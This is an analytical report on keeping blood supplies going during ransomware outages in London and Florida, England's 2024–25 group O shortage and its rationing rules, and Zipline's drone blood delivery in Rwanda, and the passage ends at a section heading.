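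Electronic issue requires a computer, so staff now had to test every matched unit by hand. The laboratories could not keep up. Digital Health's *Blood transfusion IT systems restored at Guy's and St Thomas'* reports that the trust's chief executive, Ian Abbs, told staff on 1 October that group-specific crossmatching had not been possible "at scale" since the attack. The two trusts used group O red cells instead.

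Gail Miflin, chief medical officer of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), England's blood service, appealed for more group O donors, according to Digital Health's *NHS issues urgent call for O-type blood donors following London cyber attack*. Patients with antibodies to other markers still needed more careful matching. NHSBT's specialist laboratory in Tooting took on extra crossmatching for some of the affected hospitals. Musabaike (2024), in *RCI turnaround times*, expected this to last about three months. Part of Tooting's routine work had to move elsewhere, so Musabaike warned other hospitals that their tests might take longer.

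The switch to group O also caused problems for other hospitals. Suppose a hospital transfuses 100 units of red cells a day and half its patients are group O. Normally it needs about 50 group O units. If it can no longer match anyone, it needs 100, while its A, B and AB units go unused and approach their expiry dates. Ghosh and Sun (2024) described an internal memo in which King's asked its group O staff to give blood. The extra demand contributed to a national shortage of group O, which outlasted the attack by many months.

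Transfusion was among the last services to recover. Silicon UK reported that, nearly two months after the attack, Synnovis had restored substantial parts of its systems but thought transfusion might not work fully until the autumn. On 1 October, 120 days after the attack, Abbs announced that Guy's and St Thomas' could again issue every blood group. The same day, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Amber Alert Continues for Group O Red Cells* (2024) told hospitals to expect the affected trusts' demand for group O to fall within days.

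### What is known about harm to patients in London

Official figures measure delays much better than they measure harm. The two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that by mid-June the postponed procedures included 97 cancer treatments, and the NHS had diverted 18 organs, most of them kidneys, to other trusts. Surgeons elsewhere could presumably still use those organs, but patients in south-east London who might have received them had to keep waiting. St George's, a neighbouring trust, made room for some patients the two trusts could not treat, according to NHS England (2024).

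One death has an official link to the attack. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* quotes a King's spokesperson as saying that slow blood testing was among "a number of contributing factors" in a patient's death. The trust was describing a delayed test result, not a transfusion that came late or went wrong.

The total harm remains unknown. Saira Ghafur, a consultant in respiratory medicine and digital health lead at Imperial College, told The Doctor that nobody really knew how much the cancelled and delayed tests had worsened patient outcomes. A patient whose cancer grows during a postponement may suffer the effects months later, when they are hard to link to the attack.

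### Florida: blood that could not leave the building

OneBlood supplies more than 250 hospitals in Florida and nearby states. Its products reach 80 to 90 per cent of Florida's hospitals, according to Florida Politics' *OneBlood says systems are rebooting after cyberattack*. OneBlood dates the attack to Monday 29 July 2024, but one hospital team in South Florida recalls hearing of a serious software fault the day before.

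OneBlood continued to collect, test and distribute blood, but its staff had to register donations and label units by hand. Its spokeswoman, Susan Forbes, told Pedersen (2024) that labelling held staff up most (*OneBlood in Florida says it's recovering after a cyberattack*). Hospitals cannot safely use an unlabelled unit because the label identifies the donation and gives its blood group and expiry date. The *American Hospital Association and Health-ISAC Joint Threat Bulletin* (2024) attributed the shipping delays to the amount of stock that staff had to process manually.

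OneBlood therefore had to choose what to release first. It gave priority to the products most in demand, including platelets and group O red cells, both D positive and D negative, according to *Blood Community Collaborates to Meet Urgent Blood Needs Following Disruptions at OneBlood* (2024), from the Association for the Advancement of Blood & Biotherapies (AABB), an American professional body. This was a reasonable rule to adopt in a hurry, but it didn't determine which hospitals should get the products.

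OneBlood also asked all the hospitals it served to activate their critical blood shortage protocols and keep them in force, The Record reported. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Cyberattack on blood center continues to disrupt hospitals* that Tallahassee Memorial postponed two complex planned operations and arranged supplies from another distributor.

*Cybersecurity Attack on South Florida Hospital System Leads to Valuable Lessons Learned* (Ginzburg, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account from inside a hospital. Blood stocks were already low because a liver transplant the night before had used 100 units. A crisis group drawn from five hospitals counted the remaining stock three times a day and sent the figures to staff. The chief medical officer and the transfusion service enforced a modified transfusion policy, and anyone who ordered red cells or platelets saw a pop-up reminder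 of the criteria. Surgeons deferred planned cases that might need a lot of blood. The hospitals split platelet doses, extended how long they could store platelets, and told trauma teams to use less on patients who were stable or beyond saving.

After 72 hours, only platelets were still short. Ginzburg and colleagues mention no reports of acute harm from the reduced use and suggest that the hospital may previously have used more blood than it needed. A week of restraint is weak evidence for that, because surgeons had postponed operations on some of the patients most likely to need blood, and harm from a withheld transfusion may not be obvious at the time.

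### How other blood centres helped

More than 50 community blood centres and 90 hospital-based ones collect blood in the United States, and no central authority controls the supply, so OneBlood needed volunteers. *An interorganizational task force for disasters affecting US blood supply* (Ramsey and Berry, 2025) describes the procedure for getting help. A blood centre in trouble contacts AABB, which quickly sets up a conference call with the main civilian and military collection organisations. If those organisations activate the task force, its members hold calls once or twice a day and arrange shipments until ordinary supply channels can cope.

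The task force began work on the evening of 29 July, the day of the attack. Twenty centres sent about 3,700 units of red cells and 1,400 of platelets. An even split among 250 hospitals would have given each about 15 units of red cells and 6 of platelets for the whole emergency, so OneBlood's own staff must still have supplied a large part of what patients needed. The shipments could help most at hospitals that were about to run out. Ramsey and Berry credit the task force with sustaining patient care, but Berry directs it and Ramsey is a former member, so their assessment is not independent.

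OneBlood's software passed its checks and returned at reduced capacity after about a week. Forbes said in the statement quoted by The Capitolist that manual labelling would continue during the changeover. By Monday 5 August, she had told Healthcare Dive that automated labelling had resumed. Two days later, OneBlood needed no further blood from other centres, according to AABB's *Disaster Task Force Remains Active to Ensure Continued Adequacy and Stability* (2024). OneBlood declared distribution normal on 8 August, ten days after the attack. In January 2025, ransomware disrupted New York Blood Center Enterprises for a similar period, and AABB's task force again arranged shipments.

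Much of the difference between ten days and four months must come from how long each organisation took to rebuild its software. The kind of help available also mattered. A centre in another state can send units that are already labelled, but outside help with matching is harder to arrange because another laboratory needs a sample from each patient and time to test it.

### Errors during downtime

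Cyberattacks are only one cause of software downtime. Rowley and colleagues count 41 errors in the United Kingdom in 2025 that resulted from planned or unplanned downtime, about 5 per cent of the year's reports involving information technology. The total combines errors caused by malicious attacks, technical failures and planned upgrades, with no separate figure for each. Like SHOT's other counts, it is not expressed as a rate.

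One of the 41 shows how a rule meant to protect a limited service can delay blood. While its laboratory system was unavailable during a cyberattack, a hospital temporarily required the clinical haematology team to authorise blood for surgical patients in advance. SHOT does not name the hospital or the attack. One patient due to have a coronary artery bypass graft, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart, was borderline anaemic and likely to need a transfusion during or around the operation.

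Nobody had requested compatible red cells through the interim process before the patient went into theatre, so the haematology team had not authorised any and the laboratory had not prepared any. When the clinical team contacted the laboratory during the operation, staff said no blood had been approved. The team then had to urgently call the on-call haematologist, and the blood came late. Rowley and colleagues class the delay as avoidable and attribute it to unfamiliarity with the contingency plan.

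The interim rule had a sensible purpose, since a haematologist can direct manual testing to the patients most likely to need blood. There is usually time to ask before a planned operation. The hospital could have kept the rule and added a question about blood to the checks before surgery, so that no patient at risk of bleeding went into theatre without an answer. For a patient already on the operating table, it could have let the laboratory start preparing units during the call to the haematologist.

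Working by hand also removes checks that staff may not realise they rely on. Davies and Rowley (2025), in *Errors Related to Information Technology (IT)*, describe a hospital that switched off electronic label verification after an attack on its laboratory system, because other functions would not work with it on. Busy laboratory staff, interrupted while checking by eye, swapped the labels on two units of plasma. Ward staff noticed that the numbers on one unit did not match and sent it back. Both units were for the same patient, so the main danger was probably a false record of which donor's plasma the patient had received. Downtime accounted for 22 of the 181 near misses in that part of the 2024 data, many of them linked to cyberattacks.

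### What staff need to allocate by hand

Without software, the only reliable stock figure is a recent count. A count made in South Florida before the liver transplant would have been wrong by 100 units the next morning, so three counts a day were worth the effort. Hospitals also need to know what supply to expect, and Ginzburg and colleagues ask suppliers for real-time information and forecasts for the next 24 to 48 hours.

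Extra stock gives staff time to organise. The systematic review *Lessons learned from crises in blood donation services* found that services often build buffer stocks and agree to support one another. Stockpiling works better for red cells than for platelets.

Staff also need practice at working by hand, and good software gives them less of it. In SHOT's *Foreword* (2025), Megan Rowley, who chairs its steering group, urges laboratories to preserve knowledge of the processes underlying their systems. *Emergency preparedness, resilience and response guidance for UK hospital transfusion teams* advises hospitals to keep continuity plans in the transfusion laboratory as well as in emergency command rooms. The heart surgery case suggests that rehearsals should include surgeons and anaesthetists, because laboratory staff apparently knew the interim rule but the people who had to make the request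 did not.

When the software returns, somebody has to enter what staff wrote on paper during the outage. A result left in a folder could harm a patient years later. Davies and Rowley report a similar failure after the planned replacement of a laboratory system. For one patient with an old antibody, the new system held only a note telling staff to look up the details in the previous one. A scientist missed the note, recent screens had been negative, and the patient received red cells carrying the marker that the antibody attacks.

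Someone must also have the authority to refuse requests. In South Florida the chief medical officer had that authority within the hospital, but neither the hospital nor the task force could tell OneBlood how to divide its stock. Ginzburg and colleagues want an allocation formula for future crises, open information about who receives what, and priority for trauma and transplant centres. They also want regulators to agree in advance on a reciprocal labelling process for blood suppliers. Their own hospital treats trauma and transplant patients and would gain from that priority, so the hospitals that would receive less would need to agree to a formula.

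## England's group O blood shortage, July 2024 to July 2025

NHSBT declared an amber alert for group O red cells on 25 July 2024, seven weeks after the attack on Synnovis, and lifted it on 21 July 2025. Under England's blood shortage plan, hospitals must restrict their use of blood during an amber alert. NHSBT warned twice in those 361 days that it might have to declare a red alert, the most severe level.

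Staff in London had to work without software. During the national alert, the ordering system kept taking requests, and people intervened by questioning orders, limiting who could receive O D negative cells and asking hospitals to hold less stock.

### How hospitals order blood

Hospital laboratories request blood through NHSBT's Online Blood Ordering System (OBOS), which passes their orders to NHSBT's main computer system, Pulse. A laboratory can place single orders or set up standing orders that repeat every one to four weeks. According to NHSBT's *OBOS User Guide* (2026), OBOS sends each standing order to Pulse eight days before delivery. NHSBT staff then allocate specific donations to the order. Once they start, the hospital has to telephone to change it.

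People make many of the decisions even in normal times. If NHSBT cannot supply the red cells a hospital wants, its staff ring the hospital and agree on a substitute. Pulse records who agreed, but OBOS does not show the name, so hospital staff who want to know must ask. To switch from D negative to D positive cells, the hospital must amend the order itself. Staff who amend or cancel an order must select a reason from a list. For an emergency delivery, they must also name the requesting clinician, choose a justification and telephone NHSBT.

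Planning software works in the background. An old account by its vendor, ToolsGroup, describes a system that forecast demand for each product and blood group at each hospital, and automatically restocked eight hospitals. It is unclear how much of this automatic restocking remains, beyond the draft top-up orders that some laboratories still receive. The OBOS guide includes an icon for a "VMI Order" (vendor-managed inventory, in which the supplier decides when to restock a customer), but its contents list has no section on such orders, so the icon may be left over from a discontinued service.

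NHSBT plans to replace its planning tools with a system that would forecast demand and plan stock and distribution. Its notice to potential suppliers, *Supply Chain Planning Solution* (2025), estimated the contract at £6.3 million before tax, starting on 1 September 2026. The notice lists vendor-managed inventory as a possible part of the purchase and "AI-enhanced planning" as one of several ideas to explore. techUK's *NHS Blood and Transplant* (2026), written after a discussion with suppliers, described the existing tools as legacy systems that lacked flexibility and integration. NHSBT probably relied on those tools throughout the alert.

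### The four levels of the shortage plan

The National Blood Transfusion Committee, which promotes good transfusion practice in England, writes the shortage plan, and NHSBT declares which level applies. The plan originally had green, amber and red levels. The 2022 version, *A Plan for NHS Blood and Transplant and Hospitals to Address Red Cell Shortages*, also includes a pre-amber level.

NHSBT measures its stock in days of supply, meaning how long the stock would last at the usual rate of demand. It normally aims to hold about six days of red cells and usually triggers an amber alert when a blood group falls below two days, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *Bulletin January 2023 Number 201* (2023).

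The table combines the definitions on NHSBT's *Blood stocks* page with the main red cell measures in the Blood Stocks Management Scheme's *Blood Component Shortage Alert* (2022). Each level includes the measures from the previous level.

| Level | When it applies | What hospitals do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Supply meets demand | Follow normal good practice |
| Pre-amber | Less blood is available | Reduce stock where possible, keep O D negative cells for O D negative patients, and return unused reserved units to stock within 24 hours |
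| Amber | The shortage affects clinical activity | Reduce emergency stocks where safe, consider O D positive emergency cells for men and for women over 50, and return unused units within 12 hours |
| Red | The shortage is severe and prolonged | Cut use by a percentage, authorise every request under local policy, and return unused units within 4 hours where practicable |

Hospitals turn these levels into local rules. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, for example, has written all four into its transfusion policy. The Scottish National Blood Transfusion Service's *SNBTS/NHSS Integrated Blood Shortage Plan* (2024) describes how clinicians from the United Kingdom's four national blood services agreed on common patient categories for use in every shortage plan.

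The thresholds do not automatically determine the decision. *Red cell stock critical incident lessons learned* describes two national incidents that NHSBT declared in 2021, even though total red cell stock never fell below about five days. Stocks of some blood groups had fallen further and were forecast to keep falling, and the pandemic had made supply and demand harder to predict.

England's first amber alert came in October 2022, when NHSBT (2022) expected red cell stock to drop below two days' supply. Its instructions to hospitals included postponing elective surgery and considering transfusion only for patients in the plan's first two categories. The 2024 alert covered only group O and was less restrictive at first. It told hospitals to delay non-urgent major surgery only for patients whose anaemia had not been diagnosed and treated.

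### A year at amber

By 25 July 2024, NHSBT had less than two days' supply of O D negative cells. *Group O Red Cell Shortage* (2024), a letter to hospitals from NHSBT's chief medical officer and the committee's chair, attributed the shortage to the extra 1.7 days' supply that the London hospitals had needed since the attack, variable weather, and many unfilled appointments at donor centres in towns and cities. The letter predicted that the alert would last at least four weeks.

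NHSBT's *Blood Supply update* (2025), a paper for its board, gives 29,000 O D negative units as 14 per cent of those issued over 12 months. That implies a total of about 207,000 a year, or 570 a day, so the 1.7 days of extra demand from London came to nearly 1,000 units. Donors more than made up for that at first, giving over 3,000 additional O D negative units in the first four weeks of the alert.

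The improvement did not last. On 1 October, NHS Blood and Transplant warned that O D negative stocks could reach the red level in three to four weeks, because demand had risen and fewer existing donors were eligible. It asked hospitals to accept units close to expiry, and to accept units carrying the K marker for patients who could safely receive them.

It also promoted carrying O D positive cells alongside O D negative ones on air ambulances, which carry emergency blood for patients whose blood group is unknown. According to the UK Red Alert Plans Group's *UK Red Alert Plans Meeting Minutes* (2024), staff contacted the national lead for major trauma about this and reinforced the advice to use O D positive cells for men and for people past childbearing age. By late November stocks had improved, but England was forecast to stay at amber until at least January. A shortage of B D negative cells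 was adding to demand for O D negative cells, which hospitals would receive instead.

The committee meanwhile revised its shortage plan. On 25 October, Chowdhury (2024), in *Updated NBTC Red Cell Shortage Plan*, asked hospitals to review the new edition, which changed the red-level actions and patient categories. The early October forecast had put the red alert at the end of the month. If that had been right, hospitals would have had about a week to learn the new rules before applying them.

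The second warning came on 21 May 2025, with tighter controls on orders. NHSBT set up an incident response later that month and returned to pre-amber on 21 July.

NHSBT also sent blood to Ireland during the shortage. The Medical Independent (2025) reported that Ireland had imported D negative units from NHSBT six times between July 2024 and August 2025. A delivery in March 2025 included 250 O D negative units. Another in June, weeks after NHSBT had warned English hospitals of a red alert, included 50. These amounts were small, as 250 units is less than half a day's English supply, and blood services have good reason to help one another because each may need help later.

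Blood also came into England from Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Some of the screening and blood group information that NHSBT needed was missing, and staff had difficulty entering the units into Pulse, according to the minutes of the UK Red Alert Plans Group (2025). Staff therefore could not readily use the blood, as with OneBlood's unlabelled units in Florida.

### How staff restricted demand

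In July 2024, NHSBT asked clinicians to transfuse one unit at a time unless the patient was bleeding or on a regular transfusion programme. It asked them to wait until haemoglobin fell to 70 grams per litre before transfusing most other patients. The treating clinician still made the decision.

Some hospitals reserved transfusion decisions for more senior staff. Four days after the alert began, Sandwell and West Birmingham NHS Trust's *Group 'O' red cell shortage* (2024) told staff that only consultants should make transfusion decisions. The national guidance calls for this kind of restriction only at red alert. Asking a consultant makes sense when a ward patient's haemoglobin is falling slowly, because there is time to discuss alternatives such as iron. Patients with major haemorrhage need an exception, for the same reasons that emergency release needs advance approval.

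The controls of May 2025 extended to individual orders. In NHSBT's *Group O red cell shortage* (2025), its medical director for transfusion and the committee's chair told hospitals that when a patient's blood group was unknown, they should keep O D negative cells for women who could still become pregnant and give O D positive cells to "males and females over 50". That phrase could mean men of any age or only men over 50. The difference is large because many badly injured patients are young men. NHSBT's *Stock Update* (2025), a letter of December 2025, added a comma after "males", which made clear that the phrase covered men of any age.

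The paediatric specialist updating the national guideline did not feel able to endorse O D positive cells for children outside a red alert, because there was too little evidence on the risk. The UK Red Alert Plans Group discussed two years of trauma records covering about 1,600 severely injured children, but the records did not show what blood the children had received. Air ambulance directors agreed to look through their own cases from the previous year.

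Hospitals also had to state in the notes field in OBOS when O D negative cells were for an air ambulance team, a major trauma centre, maternity patients, or a named O D negative patient who could not have O D positive cells. NHSBT warned that all other O D negative orders "may be challenged".

This let NHSBT staff override an order before filling it, and it recorded the hospital's reason with the request. A standing order reaches Pulse eight days ahead, which leaves ample time for a telephone call. But the letter sets out no procedure for settling a disagreement. Only NHSBT staff can see the national stock, and only the hospital can see the patient. An urgent order could be delayed while they argue, unless they have agreed beforehand who decides.

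NHSBT also told hospitals not to build up O D negative stock for the bank holiday, and to order extra deliveries if they ran short. A few extra units are a sensible precaution for one laboratory, but if 200 laboratories each add five, they take 1,000 units from the national stock, nearly two days' supply, and most may sit unused in refrigerators.

Other measures tried to change hospitals' ordering habits without intervening in individual orders. Every month, hospitals received a report comparing their use of O D negative cells with that of similar hospitals, and NHSBT planned a pilot to help those whose use was unusually high. After the alert, NHSBT went further with platelets. From 16 December 2025, it issued A D negative and AB D negative platelets only for named patients, so hospitals could no longer order them for general stock.

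### Dividing a shortage among five hospitals

At amber, hospitals must prepare for NHSBT to send them less blood than they order. The simplest way to divide a shortage is to cut every order by the same percentage:

hospital's share = its order × available stock ÷ total orders

In an invented example, five hospitals order 100 units of O D negative cells and the blood service has 70. Hospital A is a trauma centre.

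| Hospital | Order | Equal percentage cut | All of A's order exempt | Only A's emergency units exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trauma centre) | 40 | 28 | 40 | 34 |
| B | 30 | 21 | 15 | 18 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With an equal cut, every hospital receives 70 per cent of its order. If the service then exempts A, the trauma centre, A gains 12 units, 6 from B and 2 each from C, D and E. The other four hospitals then receive half of what they ordered.

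The same percentage cut can do more harm at a small hospital. Suppose hospital E needs at least 6 units to keep emergency blood in its operating theatre and maternity ward. The equal cut leaves it with 7, but exempting hospital A leaves it with fewer than 6. A bleeding patient at E may then have to wait for a delivery, even though A has received enough for all its planned operations and emergencies.

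The last column shows a narrower exemption. Of the 40 units ordered by A, the trauma centre, 25 are for emergencies and 15 for planned treatment. The service protects the 25, then divides the remaining 45 units of supply among the other 75 ordered, filling 60 per cent of each hospital's unprotected order. A gets 34 units and E keeps its minimum of 6. NHSBT can make this kind of distinction because hospitals state the purpose of an order in its notes field. The distinction also gives hospitals a reason to describe as much as they can as emergency stock, so the service needs some way to check.

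Hospitals can also exploit an equal percentage cut by ordering more than they need. If B expects a cut and asks for 60 units instead of 30, total orders rise to 130 and each hospital receives about 54 per cent of its order. B gets 32 units, more than it originally wanted, while A's share falls from 28 to about 22. The Blood Stocks Management Scheme's red-level guidance avoids this by basing percentage cuts on a hospital's normal use rather than its latest order. But a hospital that has already stopped using O D negative cells unnecessarily starts from a lower figure and has less left to cut.

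### The stock already in hospitals

None of these shares depends on how much stock a hospital already holds, which may be a lot. NHSBT estimated in its board paper that hospitals held 3,664 O D negative units at the end of June 2025, more than six days' supply. NHSBT itself would hold only about 1,140 at the two-day threshold for an amber alert. O D negative cells made up a fifth of all red cells in hospitals. Hospitals need to keep much of that stock ready for emergencies, but it is spread over many sites and cannot easily be moved to one that runs short.

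The alert levels are based only on the stock NHSBT holds. In March 2024, the UK Red Alert Plans Group's *UK Red Alert Plans Meeting Minutes* (2024) recorded a proposal to measure hospital stock too. Members noted that this would change every threshold and require new versions of guidance they had just updated.

Even the estimate of hospital stock is uncertain, because it extrapolates from the hospitals that report. NHSBT asked for daily figures during the alert, but hospitals are usually expected to report less often. *Blood Stocks Management's (BSMS) VANESA data entry recommendations for hospitals* (Gaskin, 2025) raised the recommended minimum from 15 to 20 red cell stock entries a month in September 2025. Staff enter these figures by hand, alongside their other work.

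According to the National Blood Transfusion Committee's *Hospital Blood Data Integration Project (HoBDIP)* page, amber alerts exposed how little anyone knew about stock across the whole system. The project is testing software that would collect stock data automatically from laboratory systems at around 10 to 15 hospitals. The software would then link each unit's donation number to NHSBT's records, so staff could trace the unit from donor to patient.

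Australia gives the supplier a more direct role. Under its national contingency plan, hospitals report their stock daily during a shortage, and the supplier adjusts their orders. In the five-hospital example, an Australian supplier that saw 25 unused units in B's refrigerator could send B fewer than 21 and give the difference to E. The English system in 2025 relied more on hospitals to cut their own orders and on NHSBT staff to question orders that looked wrong. The Australian system should respond faster when a hospital is about to run out, if the daily counts are accurate. It also makes the supplier more accountable if a hospital whose order it cut then has to treat an unexpected haemorrhage.

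### Testing the claimed savings

In June 2026 the National Blood Transfusion Committee and NHSBT won an award from the Royal College of Pathologists for their work together. According to the committee's announcement, *RCPath Award* (2026), the partnership "reduced blood use by 20%", saved 12,000 O D negative units and helped to end the alert. The announcement gives no period or baseline for either figure.

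The 20 per cent figure cannot refer to England's total use of red cells over the year. NHSBT's board paper reports that demand for red cells fell by 1 per cent in the financial year to March 2025, as it had the year before. A 20 per cent fall would have been more than 200,000 units, since hospitals order well over a million a year. Use could have fallen further after March, but the board paper, presented in July, describes only a slight downward trend.

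The two claimed figures are also inconsistent over a full year. Twelve thousand units is about 6 per cent of annual O D negative issues. It would be 20 per cent of 60,000 units, which is about 15 weeks of O D negative issues. The 20 per cent may therefore refer to a shorter period, a group of hospitals or one kind of use, such as emergency stock.

The figure of 12,000 is plausible on its own, but lower orders do not always mean that patients received less blood. If a hospital cuts its usual stock from 30 units to 20, it orders 10 fewer units once, then goes back to replacing what it uses. When it rebuilds its stock, it orders 10 extra units. NHSBT evidently expected such orders in July 2025, when its letter *Red Cell Shortage* (2025) announced the return to pre-amber and asked hospitals to spread any restocking over six to eight weeks.

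Restrictions on emergency use also could not reduce much of the demand for O D negative cells. The 29,000 units in the board paper, more than twice the claimed saving, were substitutes for Ro, a blood type that is most common in people of Black heritage and that patients with sickle cell disease often need. When Ro blood is scarce, D negative cells can replace it because they, too, usually lack the markers these patients must avoid.

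NHSBT's undated notice *Updated O D Negative red cells guidance published* reports that O D negative cells made up 13.3 per cent of what hospitals requested but 14.5 per cent of what they received. NHSBT attributed the widening gap to the difficulty of supplying Ro blood. More Ro donors would therefore relieve pressure on the O D negative supply in a way that ordering fewer O D negative cells could not.

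Stock levels improved after the incident response began in late May. NHSBT's *Chief Executive's Report* (2025) gives an increase of 3.3 days of stock overall, with 5.2 days for O D positive cells but only 1 day for O D negative. NHSBT had never before recorded a rise between the end of May and the end of August.

Higher donations or lower total use must have contributed, because stocks of O D positive cells rose more than any other figure in the report. Those stocks should have fallen if hospitals had only given O D positive cells to patients who would otherwise have received O D negative ones. At the UK Red Alert Plans Group two days after the alert ended, NHSBT's representatives chiefly credited hospitals for reducing demand, while its letter to hospitals also praised donors' response to National Blood Week in June.

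The board paper attributes the continuing problem largely to supply. Staff were turning away 18 per cent of donors at their appointments, up from a low of 8 per cent, mainly because of low haemoglobin. NHSBT estimated that it lost about 3,000 donations a week to this increase. Twelve thousand units equals four weeks of these losses, although only a minority of those donors would have been O D negative.

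A count of units saved also leaves out any harm to patients. In SHOT's case of the woman who received O D positive cells by mistake, the laboratory was trying to conserve O D negative blood during a national shortage. One case cannot show how often restrictions contributed to errors, but it is reason enough to count wrong and delayed transfusions alongside the blood saved when assessing the alert.

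### Rationing blood for massive bleeding

If a red alert left too little blood even for emergencies, hospitals would have to decide which bleeding patients to treat. The National Blood Transfusion Committee's *Guidance and Triage Tool for the Rationing of Blood for Massively Bleeding Patients* (2021) covers this situation. The committee first wrote it during the coronavirus pandemic and based it on a Canadian framework. It applies only when demand greatly exceeds supply and every other measure has failed. In July 2024, NHSBT told hospitals to review it, but the shortage never reached red, so they did not have to apply it.

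The guidance covers patients who need, or will probably need, massive transfusion, for which it offers several definitions, including four or more units of red cells in an hour. All such patients should have access to the available alternatives, such as drugs that help blood clot, early surgery, and equipment that collects a patient's own lost blood and returns it. Staff then apply exclusion criteria to decide who receives donated blood.

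Staff must reassess patients who are not receiving blood at least every 24 hours, in case their condition improves or the shortage ends. For patients who are receiving blood, the triage team must review the case at the start and after every 8 units, or more often if necessary. A patient receiving 4 units an hour would therefore have a second review after two hours.

At each review, the team considers how much blood the patient has used and will probably need, and whether surgery or another procedure can stop the bleeding. It also calculates a SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems for a total of up to 24 points. A patient should move to palliative care if the score is above 11, they still need large amounts of blood, and there is no foreseeable way to control the bleeding. People apply this fixed rule without machine learning, but there is considerable room for disagreement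 about whether bleeding can be controlled.

The committee recommends that experienced doctors and senior managers who are not caring for the patients help to make these decisions. This spares front-line clinicians from having to refuse blood to their own patients, and people outside the case may find it easier to compare patients. But the team has to be available at once. In the national audit, half the patients received their first unit within 20 minutes of activation, so a team that takes an hour to assemble would often arrive after the first decision had been made by default. The main text sets no time limit for assembling the team.

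It is also unclear who would be accountable for a refusal. The main text gives the leader of the triage team "final responsibility, authority, and accountability over clinical decisions", but a disclaimer on every page makes treatment decisions "the responsibility of the treating clinician". Suppose the team refuses blood to a patient, and the surgeon believes ten more minutes and four more units would stop the bleeding. The main text requires the surgeon to accept the refusal. The surgeon could cite the disclaimer to claim the authority to go ahead, but would then also be responsible under it if the team's refusal turned out to be wrong.

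The committee does require staff to document every decision accurately when it is made, so a reviewer could at least establish who refused the blood and why. It also expects each NHS trust to have a local triage policy. That policy could remove the conflict by making the team leader responsible for decisions on donated blood and the treating clinician responsible for the rest of the patient's care. It would also need to specify who can grant the surgeon's request for four more units and how quickly they must reply.

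## Delivering blood by autonomous drone in Rwanda

NHSBT staff could question an order while the blood was still in their own store. Once a unit has left, its destination is harder to change, especially if there is no driver to telephone. Zipline, an American company, has run a drone delivery service for the Rwandan government since 14 October 2016, the launch date given in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Its pilotless drones fly to a hospital, drop a package by parachute and return. The journey is automated, but people still decide who gets the blood.

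WXXI News' *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026) describes an emergency from April 2026. Noella Mukanoheli, nine months pregnant and bleeding heavily, took three hours to reach a doctor. She went by motorbike to a clinic that had no doctor, then spent two hours in an ambulance covering about 16 kilometres. Kabgayi Hospital had no blood of her group, so two drones brought some from Zipline's centre at Muhanga. The flight takes four minutes, compared with half an hour by road. She and her baby survived. Her doctor told her she would have died without the drones. That may well be true, but the drones shortened only the wait for blood, not the three-hour journey to a doctor.

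### From request to drop

The national blood bank sends stock to Zipline's distribution centres two or three times a week, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care*. The government owns the stock, and Zipline stores and packs it. Hospitals keep their own red cells and order more to restock or for an emergency. They cannot store platelets, frozen plasma or cryoprecipitate, so these stay at the centres until a hospital needs them.

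Bainbridge (2019), in *Special Report*, followed an order through the Muhanga centre. Hospital staff request blood by telephone, text message, WhatsApp or email. A Zipline employee takes the order and keeps in touch with the hospital while a colleague packs the units in a cardboard box with a paper parachute. Another operator scans a code on the box to confirm the destination and the correct drone. Staff fit the drone's wings and battery, look for damage, and check the moving parts with an app. Meanwhile, an operator in the centre's "Crow's Nest" asks Rwandan air traffic control for clearance, which usually comes immediately. Knowledge at Wharton reports that staff need less than 10 minutes to fill an order and launch it.

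| Step | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hospital staff choose what to order | Carries the message |
| Queue and packing | Zipline staff process the order and pack the units | Keeps stock records |
| Loading | An operator scans the box | Confirms the destination and drone |
| Pre-flight check | Operators inspect the drone | Checks components, using computer vision |
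| Launch | Air traffic control gives clearance and an operator launches | Readies the drone to fly its route |
| Flight | An operator monitors it | Steers the drone |
| Drop | Zipline staff alert the hospital, whose staff collect the box | Guides the descent and releases the box |

Computer vision, which interprets camera images, is the clearest use of machine learning here. Pierre Kayitana, Zipline's country director, also told WXXI News that AI software on the drone decides how to avoid wind and reach the hospital faster. Bainbridge describes a preset flight path, so the software may have changed since 2019. In both accounts, the software controls the flight and does not choose which hospital gets the blood.

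When two hospitals want the same scarce units, Zipline's staff decide how to allocate them. Bainbridge and Knowledge at Wharton give no rule for which order staff should fill first, and they don't explain who approves a substitute when the requested blood group is out of stock. In England, NHSBT staff settle this medical question by ringing the hospital.

A queue for the launcher is easier to manage. Kayitana said that a drone leaves every 50 seconds on average, carrying blood, medicines, vaccines or other supplies. If Zipline's two centres share these flights equally, each launches one every 100 seconds. At that pace, waiting behind five packages would delay an emergency order by just over 8 minutes, twice the flight time to Kabgayi. Moving the order to the front would delay each of the five packages by less than two minutes.

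### Stopping a drone in flight

An operator can have a drone wait in a preset holding pattern while other aircraft pass. The drone can also detect a fault and return to base automatically. In TechNet-21's *Zipline LLC drone delivery service operation*, Israel Bimpe of Zipline's operations team says that civil aviation authorities approve the routes in advance and can monitor flights in real time. The drone comes down under a large parachute if air traffic control orders Zipline to clear the airspace immediately, if the weather is too severe for flying, or if its backup systems fail. Controllers can also prevent a flight by refusing Zipline the permission it needs to launch, according to Times Aerospace's *Zipping to the rescue*.

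American documents are more specific about these powers, although they do not apply in Rwanda. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Certificate of Waiver* (2022), valid until 30 November 2026, lets one pilot operate up to six Zipline drones at once. The pilot must end operations as soon as safely possible if people are in danger, another aircraft enters the operating area or the satellite positioning signal fails. The FAA can also cancel or delay any flight for safety reasons or because Zipline has broken the terms.

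The FAA allowed only one aircraft per pilot for a different class of delivery flights in Pea Ridge, Arkansas, and any change to that ratio would need further approval (*Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*, 2022). A pilot responsible for six drones has less time to deal with a problem on any one of them, so more depends on the automatic response.

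A pilot can override the drone's software only while the radio link works. Under the waiver, a drone that loses the link must follow a predetermined route to restore it. If that fails, the drone must end its flight as soon as it safely can. People therefore have to choose this response before take-off.

### When a flight fails

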